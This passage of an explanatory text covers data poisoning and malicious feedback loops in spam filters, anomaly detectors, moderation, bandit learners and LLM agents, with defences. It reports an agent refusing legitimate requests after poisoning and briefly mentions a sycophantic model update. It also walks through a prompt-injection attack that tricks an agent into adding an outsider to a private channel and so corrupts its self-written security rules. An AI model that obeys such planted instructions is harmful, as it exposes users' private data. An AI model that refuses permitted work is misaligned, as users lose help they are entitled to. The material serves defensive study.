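Beneficial and malicious loops differ in their purpose, the information they use and who is harmed by their mistakes. The table compares speed limits with the false ratings that raised a bad charger in a shop's rankings.

| Question | Speed limits | False ratings for the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | A government that voters can remove | The seller |
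| Is the signal independent of the attacker? | Mostly: police and hospitals count the injured | No: the seller's false ratings produced the sales |
| Does correction strengthen as harm grows? | Usually: more deaths bring more pressure for lower limits | Only if complaints outweigh the extra sales |
| Who bears the cost? | Drivers, most of whom are also pedestrians | Buyers and honest sellers |
| Can the change be reversed? | Yes: the government can raise the limit again | Not fully: the later sales remain on record |

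No single answer is decisive, because an honest regulator can set a good target and still rely on false information, and a harmless change to a website may be impossible to undo. For attacks on defences, the question about the signal usually matters most, because the attacker can corrupt the signal without changing the defender's target.

The list leaves out whether the feedback is positive or negative because that doesn't determine whether a loop is beneficial. Positive feedback can spread a benefit. For example, when fewer adults smoke, fewer teenagers have smokers to copy, so fewer start, and smoking becomes even rarer.

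Negative feedback can do serious harm if its sensor is wrong. An automatic insulin pump gives more insulin when it measures high blood sugar. If its sensor is stuck at a high reading, the pump keeps giving insulin even when the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low. A pump that responds more strongly to high readings would do more damage. Correction that strengthens as measured harm grows therefore helps only when the measurement is accurate.

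### A spam filter that learns too much from spam

An attacker can corrupt a defence even when all its training data is correctly labelled. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail its staff received. The attacker sent spam stuffed with ordinary words. Because these messages were correctly labelled as spam, the filter came to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam.

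Leaving out a smoothing step, SpamBayes scores each word as:

score = s/(s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and "invoice" appears in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which marks it as a sign of legitimate mail. If 101 attack messages all contain the word, its score rises to 0.83. If the word had been ten times as common at the start, in 20 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones, its score would rise only to 0.37. The attack therefore does the most damage to less common words, such as the names of products and people, which tend to distinguish real business emails.

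In the experiment, attack messages made up 1 per cent of a training set of about 10,000 messages. When each contained 90,000 words common on Usenet, an old network of discussion forums, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. People would have to search their spam folder for real messages or turn the filter off, and either way they would see more spam.

The attack was less subtle than the figure of 1 per cent makes it sound. At 2 per cent, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail, so an operator who looked at message length would have noticed them. A more precise attack needs fewer words. A company that wants to keep a rival's bid from being read can send spam containing the words the bid is likely to use. By adding 300 such messages to 5,000 ordinary ones, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of a message's words changed how the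 filter classified 60 per cent of the 20 messages tested.

These experiments test only one link of the loop, because the researchers trained each filter once and then checked how it classified mail. To complete the loop, the filter would have to label its own training data. Legitimate mail that it wrongly put in the spam folder would then count as spam at the next retraining and raise the spam scores of the words in it. Users could break the loop by moving such mail back to the inbox, but many rarely look in their spam folder.

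Nelson and colleagues also describe an example outside email, from earlier work by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that wrote its own rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker first behaved suspiciously enough for Autograph to start learning from its traffic, then sent traffic that resembled ordinary use. As a result, Autograph wrote rules that blocked ordinary users. Chung and Mok called this an "allergy attack", after the way an immune system can overreact to something harmless.

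### Anomaly detectors that get used to an attack

Poisoning can also make a defence too tolerant. Internet providers look for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, by comparing current traffic with a model of normal traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a dataset. The detector raises an alarm when a measurement fits those patterns badly. If an attacker adds bursts of junk traffic to one route for a week, the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal, and a real attack there no longer stands out.

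They tested this on data from Abilene, a US research network, training the detector on one week of traffic. With clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of simulated attacks. When the attacker had increased traffic on the route by an average of 10 per cent, it missed 24 per cent. This test also covered only a single link.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a slower attack that uses the detector's own decisions. At the end of each week, the operator discards the traffic that the detector flagged and retrains the detector on the rest. Any junk traffic it missed goes into the new training set, so the next detector tolerates a little more junk, and the attacker then adds a little more. The paper calls this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heated water.

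The 2008 paper reports that the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection after raising the traffic by 5 per cent a week for three weeks. If each increase builds on the last, the extra traffic reaches about 16 per cent, so part of the improvement on 24 per cent comes from adding more traffic. Still, this is a closed-loop attack, since the detector's mistakes become its training data. *ANTIDOTE* tests it on simulated traffic, because real traffic over six months changed too much for the detector to work reliably from week to week. The attacker also keeps adding junk traffic throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the detector's tolerance would last if the junk traffic stopped.

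A simpler detector helps explain when gradual poisoning works. Suppose it keeps a running average of past readings and accepts any new reading within a distance r of that average. Each accepted reading moves the average a small fraction k of the way towards it. An attacker who supplies every reading can place each one at the same edge of the accepted range, moving the average by k·r each time. There is no limit to how far the attacker can move the average this way.

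Now suppose the attacker supplies only a share α of the readings, less than half, and the honest ones all lie at the true centre. Once the average has moved a distance d, the honest readings pull it back as fast as the attacker pushes it away when:

α·r = (1 − α)·d

The average therefore settles at d = αr/(1 − α). An attacker who controls a tenth of the readings can move it by at most a ninth of r, however long the attack lasts. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for a similar detector under limits on the attacker's share of traffic and on false alarms. It finds that poisoning works well without such limits, but that they can make it arbitrarily difficult.

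A detector's vulnerability to poisoning also depends on how it learns. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the detector's measure of variation with one based on medians, which extreme values affect far less. If the readings are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, changing the 14 to 1,000 raises the average from 12 to about 209 but leaves the median at 12. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, report that another kind of detector, a neural network that learns continually from the readings of industrial machinery, was also robust to poisoning. Gradual poisoning is therefore a weakness of some detectors, but it may not affect every system that retrains on its own accepted data.

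### False reports in content moderation

When users report harmful posts and a platform removes them, the reports act as the sensor in a negative feedback loop. A group of accounts can corrupt that sensor by reporting posts that break no rules. If the platform only removes the reported posts, the harm ends soon after the false reports stop, but if it also learns from the removals, the false reports can start a malicious feedback loop.

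Suppose a platform hides any post that 20 people report and uses hidden posts as examples of rule-breaking when it retrains its moderation model. Twenty accounts report every post in which nurses at one hospital describe unsafe staffing. After retraining, the model hides similar posts by other nurses even when nobody has reported them, and those posts also become training examples.

Let m be the number of further posts that the model hides in the next round for each wrongly hidden post it trains on, and let a be the share that the platform restores on appeal before retraining. The loop gain is:

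g = m·(1 − a)

If m is 1.5 and the platform restores a tenth of the posts, the gain is 1.35, and 20 wrongly hidden posts lead to 27, 36 and 49 in the next three rounds. The platform would have to restore more than a third of the posts to bring the gain below 1. These numbers are invented, but they show why a working appeals process matters even to people who have never had a post removed.

Mass reporting can also weaken the correction just when people need it. If moderators can check 1,000 reports a day and attackers add 9,000 to the usual 1,000, the moderators can check only a tenth of them. Some nurses will stop posting about staffing, which leaves fewer appeals and fewer legitimate examples for the model to learn from.

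A public register of AI incidents would have similar problems. If anyone could add a report, a company could file false ones about a rival. Developers might leave out their own failures if they were the only ones allowed to report. Someone who gains nothing from the result would need to verify the reports.

### A defence that learned the wrong rule from a real attack

Some AI agents now have defences that write their own security rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studied one called Self-Evolving Defense (SED). After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, SED writes a rule, stores it, and uses it in later tasks.

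Their attack uses this process exactly as its designers intended, in a simulated workplace chat program.

1. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel.
2. The agent obeys. The judge correctly marks this as harmful.
3. SED writes a rule. It should forbid membership changes that come from untrusted text, but the rule may forbid membership changes in general.
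4. The agent's own user later asks it to invite a colleague, and it refuses.

Noor and Jiang ran the test ten times with an agent based on Nemotron, a family of open models. Each run included five legitimate requests to invite or add people. When SED had learned only from a different attack, the agent completed all 50. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18 (36 per cent). The agent refused at least one legitimate request in every poisoned run, and further poisoned episodes didn't make the rule broader. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52 per cent of the requests, so the size of the effect varies widely.

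The agent still did unrelated tasks perfectly and resisted the original attack in all 60 attempts. An operator who judged SED only by the attacks it stopped would have seen no failures. Noor and Jiang cite a similar pattern in Membrane, another defence that learns from experience. When a fifth of its memory entries came from an attacker, successful attacks rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent.

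The main experiment tests only one link in the feedback loop, because the researchers froze SED's memory before measuring the refusals. When they let the agent go on to handle ordinary requests, the harm lasted but did not grow. Success on legitimate tasks recovered to 60 to 65 per cent, but the bad rule stayed in memory, and the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

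SED could also poison its own rules without an attacker. The judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague or summarising a restricted channel for somebody with permission to read it, and SED could then write a rule against them. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens. If a new rule made the judge more likely to mark similar actions as harmful, each mistake would make the next one more likely, but they didn't test for that either.

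### Agents and attacks for which it failed

The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Otherwise, nothing harmful happens and SED has nothing to learn. Noor and Jiang tested this on unprotected agents in the chat program and in a simulated bank. Nemotron followed the hidden instructions in 15 of 16 attempts and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in 13 of 16. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 followed none.

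Noor and Jiang also list DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as resistant in both settings, but the only count they give for it, 0 of 16, comes from the bank. The pattern is still a problem for SED, because the agents that most need such a defence are the ones an attacker can use to corrupt it.

Five more direct attacks on SED failed:

- Instructions planted for SED to copy into a rule did not survive, because SED wrote the rule in its own words.
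- Extra entries in memory did not bury a useful rule, because SED retrieves rules by relevance.
- Related rules, added in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe one, left its protection as strong as before or stronger.
- False evidence that something harmful had happened, such as fake logs and receipts, fooled the judge in none of ten tests.
- Splitting a harmful action into innocent-looking steps failed in all three tests.

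Some of these samples are small. An attack that worked one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time, and one that worked half the time would fail three times in a row 12.5 per cent of the time. The result with the fake logs still makes sense, because the judge looked at what the agent had done and ignored claims about it, which made the signal hard to fake. The attacker got round this by causing a real incident and relying on SED to draw too broad a conclusion from it, as the spammer did with SpamBayes.

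### Testing a new rule on legitimate cases

A defence can guard against learning rules that are too broad by testing each new rule on harmless cases first. Noor and Jiang built a check that does this before SED saves a rule. A language model generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the harmful action. The check then tests whether the rule would block them, and whether it forbids an action regardless of who asked for it. If the rule is too broad, SED rewrites it, up to twice, and the new version must still catch the original attack.

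The researchers compared the check with a simpler remedy based on Membrane, which gives SED one legitimate example alongside the attack when it writes the rule. This comparison used the second batch of runs, so it starts from 52 per cent. For gpt-oss-120b, they counted only the two tasks that the model could do reliably without poisoning.

| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
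|---|---|---|
| After poisoning | 52% | 44% |
| With one legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the check on new rules | 88% | 60% |

Both remedies still blocked all the original attacks, but neither restored full success. The check did slightly better on Nemotron and worse on gpt-oss-120b, and Noor and Jiang don't claim that it is the better method overall. It does remove the need to choose a good example by hand. It also helped more with adding several people at once, which Nemotron did in eight of ten runs, compared with three of ten when SED was given a single example.

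Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, SED narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. Half the runs still refused at least one legitimate request, so rules left too broad can't explain most of the remaining failures. In some cases the rule clearly allowed the request and the agent refused anyway, apparently because the request looked too much like the attack. An operator would therefore have to check both the rule's wording and how the agent behaves once it has the rule.

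Nelson and colleagues had tried a similar idea on spam. Before accepting a message as training data, their method trained small filters with and without it and compared how well they sorted 50 other messages. This caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the attacker who wanted to block one particular bid, because the bid hadn't arrived yet and nothing like it was among the 50 messages. Noor and Jiang's check partly avoids this problem by generating new test cases, but these are modelled on the latest attack. If a rule also blocked a very different kind of request, the check would probably miss it.

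## Ways to weaken, detect and reverse a malicious loop

An operator can limit what an attacker feeds into a loop, make the loop amplify it less, watch for slow changes, and restore an earlier state. In the simple equation for a loop, limiting the attacker's input reduces the push u, and weakening the amplification reduces the gain g. If the gain stays above 1, a smaller push only delays the growth. But when honest and malicious users choose a model's training data together, the attacker's strength is part of the gain, so limiting the attacker's input can stop the growth.

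### Limits at entry

In the earlier worked example, honest users preferred good output to bad by 2 to 1, and malicious users preferred bad to good by 10 to 1. Rare bad output grew once malicious users exceeded 5.3 per cent of all users. Suppose the platform limits how strongly any account's choices can favour one kind of output, reducing the malicious preference to 3 to 1. The loop gain of rare bad output then falls from 0.5 + 9.5φ to 0.5 + 2.5φ, where φ is the share of malicious users, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. On a platform with 10,000 honest users, the attacker would need more than 2,500 accounts instead of about 560.

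| Malicious users | Long-run share of bad output, preference 10 to 1 | The same, preference 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 31% | 0% |
| 30% | 52% | 25% |
| 50% | 94% | 75% |

In this example, the limit does not reduce honest users' influence because their preference is only 2 to 1. But it would reduce the influence of a small group with an unusually strong need, such as blind users who always choose the one accessible design. Wei and Zhang similarly object that filters that delete unusual choices can remove the genuine preferences of minority groups.

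Limits on each account do little if anyone can open a thousand accounts. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a scoring system for Tournesol, a site where people compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. Users gain trust by confirming an email address from an organisation that restricts who can have one, such as the World Health Organization. They can then vouch for others, which passes on part of their trust. With Tournesol's settings, one account's vouches can add at most four times that account's own trust to the whole site, however many fake accounts it vouches for.

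Accounts without trust can still vote, but the extra voting power the site gives them on any video can't exceed two votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' total. If 30 fully trusted people have publicly compared a video, all the untrusted accounts together get at most five votes. This limit also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. A hundred of them would share those five votes, but if 900 fake accounts joined in, the newcomers would have half a vote between them. The site also halves the weight of private comparisons because outsiders can't audit them. This gives less influence to people who keep their comparisons private because they fear retaliation, for example for supporting a video that criticises their employer.

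Solidago protects new videos least. If no trusted user has compared a video, two fake accounts each get a full vote on it. Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023, so the system is practical, but we can't infer from this how well it would withstand a well-funded attack.

### Averages that no single voter can move far

Taking the median of the ratings protects against a few extreme ones, but not if nobody honest has rated the product. A single false rating is then the median. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose choosing the score z that minimises:

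z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − θₙ| over all voters

Here θₙ is voter n's rating. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and each voter pulls it towards their own rating with the same force, however extreme the rating. One voter can therefore move the score by at most L, and F malicious voters by at most F·L.

On a scale from −5 to 5, with L set to 0.1, ten false ratings of 5 would lift an unrated charger to a score of 1 instead of 5. The limit applies to honest ratings too, so a good charger would need 50 ratings of 5 to reach the top score. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with such a limit can always recover what a majority of active voters want. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker with thousands of accounts, so it works best with some form of verification.

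### Records of where data came from

An operator can record which account, web page or model supplied each item of data. To help counter feedback loops, it can also record whether the system's own output led to the item. A shop could note that a buyer found a charger on the first page of results, and a developer could label text that a model wrote. These records don't stop an attack by themselves, but they let the operator give less weight to items that the system's output led to, or find everything that came from an account it later identifies as malicious.

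These records can be incomplete or false. A blogger who copies a chatbot's answer into a review is unlikely to label it, and an attacker can lie about a source. The records also reduce privacy, since they link people to their ratings and purchases for as long as the operator keeps them.

### Changing what comes back

The charger's falsely gained ranking brings it real sales, and those sales raise its score. A shop could break this link by showing randomly chosen chargers to 1 per cent of shoppers and scoring every charger only on sales per view in that group. First place would still bring more sales, but those sales would no longer raise the score.

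The 1 per cent of visitors in the random group would see worse results, and the shop would learn slowly. If it had 100,000 visitors a day and 500 chargers, and showed each visitor in the random group one charger, each charger would get two random views a day. At a purchase rate of 5 per cent, that is one sale every ten days. The shop might need months to identify a good new charger, and a few false purchases in the random group would greatly affect what it learned.

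Delaying updates gives moderators time to remove false ratings. If they find 60 per cent of them within a week, waiting a week before counting ratings stops that 60 per cent from having any effect. But it also delays honest complaints about overheating. The shop could count complaints immediately and delay only praise, although this would help anyone who files false complaints against a rival.

Data from outside the loop can also reduce the gain, as the results on mixing real images into training showed. When outside data are scarce, a developer can try to correct the synthetic data. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a model that generates human movements from written descriptions. The researchers retrained the model for 50 generations on real and synthetic movements. Before each retraining, a physics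 simulator replaced every synthetic movement with the closest one it could simulate, so a foot could no longer pass through the floor.

In one test with 64 real movements and an equal number of synthetic ones, the uncorrected model collapsed, while the corrected model stayed about as good as one trained only on real data. One explanation, from the paper's theory, is that correction lowers the loop gain. A correction of strength γ divides the upper limit on error growth per generation by 1 + γ. If the limit is 1.5 without correction, a correction of strength 1 reduces it to 0.75, which is below 1, so errors from earlier generations fade. The proof assumes an ideal corrector and a model that starts close to the best one available.

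This closed-loop test had no attacker. A simulator can reject an impossible movement, but it would accept a possible one that an attacker had planted. Most text has no equivalent of the laws of physics to check it against, so a simulator can't verify, for example, a claim that a charger passed a safety test.

### Learning from feedback that may be false

Researchers have proved limits on how much harm false feedback can do in one simple kind of learning loop, called a bandit problem. In this problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. For example, an advertising platform picks one of ten adverts to show and learns only whether the visitor clicked on it. The learner's regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. If 5 per cent of visitors click on the best advert when they see it, and the platform shows an advert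 with a 3 per cent click rate 10,000 times, its regret is 200 clicks.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that repeatedly searches for terms that bring up a rival's advert but never clicks on it, so that the advert looks unpopular. Many standard methods for choosing which advert to show try every option for a while and then permanently drop those that seem to perform worst. A few false results early on can make such a method drop the best advert. Because it never shows that advert again, it can't collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

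One remedy is to run several learners side by side. The fastest settles on a choice early, and false feedback can easily mislead it. The slower ones learn from a small random sample of rounds, so they receive little of the false feedback, and their results can override those of the faster ones.

Lykouris and colleagues measure an attack by its total corruption C, which adds up the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round. If rewards are clicks, C is at most the number of rounds the attacker falsifies. With K options, and with Δ as the gap in average reward between the best option and a worse one, the guarantee is roughly:

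regret ≤ the sum of (K·C + 1)/Δ over the worse options

This leaves out constants and logarithms. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved it to roughly:

regret ≤ K·C + the sum of 1/Δ over the worse options

The two limits differ greatly when the options perform similarly. If nine of the ten adverts are 2 percentage points behind the best, each falsified round adds 4,500 clicks to the first limit but 10 to the second. Actual losses may be far below these limits. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any method that performs as well as possible when nobody attacks cannot avoid some loss in proportion to C.

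Gupta and colleagues' method never drops an option completely. It works in increasingly long periods, each time giving apparently poor options a few more tries and using only data from the previous period. They prove that the limit on how much one period's false feedback can distort the estimates shrinks eightfold with each later period, much as if the loop gain were at most 1/8. But the platform has to keep showing some poor adverts and stop using older data, most of which may be honest.

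Later work extends the idea to learners that also know something about each user. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) again aims for a loss that rises linearly with C. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the best achievable regret in this setting is roughly d√T + d·C, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, 2024) compares attackers who can't adjust the false feedback to the learner's choice with attackers who can. A bot has this advantage if it sees the advert before deciding whether to click.

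*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) reports a simulated attack on a learner whose choices also use up limited resources, such as a budget. The attacker falsified up to 1,000 of 20,000 rounds. With 1,000 rounds falsified, regret was 1.33 per cent with the robust method and 2.01 per cent without it, compared with 0.76 per cent for both when there was no attack. The robust method prevented a little over half of the extra loss. The test was closed-loop, since each choice determined what the learner saw next. But the learner had a valid upper limit on the corruption from the start, which a real platform wouldn't have. If that limit was zero in the runs without an attack, the equal scores there don't show that a learner can guard against corruption without performing worse when no attack occurs.

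All these guarantees also assume that honest rewards don't depend on the learner's past choices. In the music-market experiment, false popularity made people choose the songs more often. A robust bandit method can limit the damage from false clicks, but it would treat the honest clicks that result as accurate evidence of quality.

### An adviser who earns back trust

Many systems give more weight to sources that have been right before. In the multiplicative-weights method, a forecaster takes a weighted average of its advisers' predictions and multiplies an adviser's weight by a number ε, between 0 and 1, whenever that adviser is wrong. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a forecaster with two advisers, an honest one who is right with probability μ and a malicious one who always knows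 the truth.

A malicious adviser that has to plan all its answers in advance can do almost as much damage by lying every time as by following the best possible plan. Etesami and colleagues conclude from this that the forecaster's method isn't robust. But an adviser that always lies soon loses nearly all its weight, and the forecaster's average error settles at 1 − μ, the same as with the honest adviser alone. In the long run, neither strategy does any extra harm.

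An adviser that can adapt does better. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, describe a simple strategy:

1. Lie until the honest adviser is right, which costs the malicious adviser some weight.
2. Tell the truth until the honest adviser is wrong, which restores that weight.
3. Start lying again.

This raises the forecaster's average error from 10 to 12.1 per cent if both advisers start with equal weight, the honest one is right 90 per cent of the time, and ε is 0.37. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise the average error above 1 − μ², which is 19 per cent here.

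The attacker's strategy works better when the forecaster punishes mistakes more harshly. By Bayraktar and colleagues' formula, the forecaster's error is 14.4 per cent if a mistake cuts an adviser's weight to a hundredth, and 10.2 per cent if the cut is only to nine tenths. Harsh punishment also applies to the honest adviser's rare mistakes, and these let the attacker regain influence. But with mild punishment, the forecaster takes longer to stop listening to an adviser who is always wrong. The paper also shows that an adaptive version of the method does as well as possible in the long run.

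These results come from a small mathematical model, but a platform that trusts accounts with a good record has a similar weakness. An attacker can build up trust by rating unimportant products honestly, then use that trust to dishonestly rate the product they are targeting.

### Watching for slow change

An operator who compares each version of a model only with the previous one can miss slow growth. Suppose a false claim appears in 1 per cent of answers and the loop gain is 1.05. In a sample of 1,000 answers per round, the expected count rises by only half an answer in the first round and by about two in the thirtieth, both less than the normal variation between samples. Over the 30 rounds, the expected count rises from 10 to 43. An operator who still has the first version can put the same questions to it and the latest version and see the difference clearly.

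Such a frozen comparison model must date from before the attack. It also becomes outdated, so somebody has to check whether a change reflects manipulation or just new products or slang. The operator also needs some idea of what to look for, because a thousand answers on general subjects may include none about the charger.

Operators can also keep a small random group of users on a version that doesn't learn from recent feedback. If the main version recommends the charger far more often than this one does, the loop is probably responsible. Users in this group miss improvements, which is hard to justify if those include security fixes. The comparison can also fail if the attack changes people as well as the system, since they may read the same reviews and hear the same rumours as everyone else.

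The measure matters as much as the comparison, as OpenAI found when the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in tests with users.

### Removing poison and what it leaves behind

Deleting the charger's false ratings leaves the later sales on record, and the shop can't tell which of those sales the ratings caused. The shop could ignore all sales from the period when false ratings raised the charger's position, return the charger to the third page and let it compete again. But if the charger was good, its seller would also lose genuine evidence of its quality.

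Agent memory has the same problem when poison spreads to later notes, as it did in the *MemoryDojo* tests. Records of origin could help if each note listed the earlier notes the agent had read when writing it. The operator could then delete the original poisoned note and every note that followed from it.

Deleting every suspect note may remove too much. If 1 per cent of the notes are poisoned and the agent reads ten at random for each task, about 10 per cent of tasks involve at least one poisoned note. The new notes from those tasks then count as suspect, and so do later notes that draw on them. Most of the memory may soon be suspect, although only a small part of it repeats the poisoned content.

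Rollback removes the need to trace each copy of a malicious note. The operator restores the whole memory to a version saved before the attack, but loses every legitimate note added since then. The attack can return if the agent reads the same web page again, so the operator has to block the source first.

A developer can restore an earlier model in the same way, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But if the hostile ratings stay in the training data, the next model may learn from them again. Retraining from scratch on clean data is the surest remedy, but it is expensive and works only if the developer can identify the poisoned data and any data derived from it.

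Remedies that need less computation than retraining from scratch have given mixed results. Further training on clean data removed the effects of small doses of poison from code assistants but often not those of large doses, and it weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor only slowly. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models, and found that they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computation.

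### Technical guidance and legal duties

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Its advice on poisoning includes cleaning training data, using training methods that are less sensitive to bad samples, and checking that web data haven't changed since the dataset's compiler listed them. This check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. It would catch an attacker who takes over an old website and replaces its pages, but not one whose false page was already there when the compiler listed it.

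NIST notes that attacks on a model's overall accuracy usually show up in standard performance measures. Several attacks described in earlier sections were narrower and barely changed those measures. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and it surveys other people's experiments without testing whether organisations that follow it suffer fewer attacks.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The law lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one possible step. These platforms must also have a yearly independent audit and offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. That version lets users leave a feed that has learned from their own likes, but it may not help against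 fake engagement, because a feed without profiling can still rank posts by popularity.

All but the smallest platforms also have duties that concern false reports. After a warning, a platform must suspend the handling of reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. It must also let users appeal against removals, and it can't leave appeal decisions entirely to software. Successful appeals can lower the loop gain, as in the example of the nurses' posts.

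There is little evidence yet of how much these duties reduce manipulation. The Commission's case against TikTok over the Romanian election, which directly concerns this kind of risk, was still open in October 2026.
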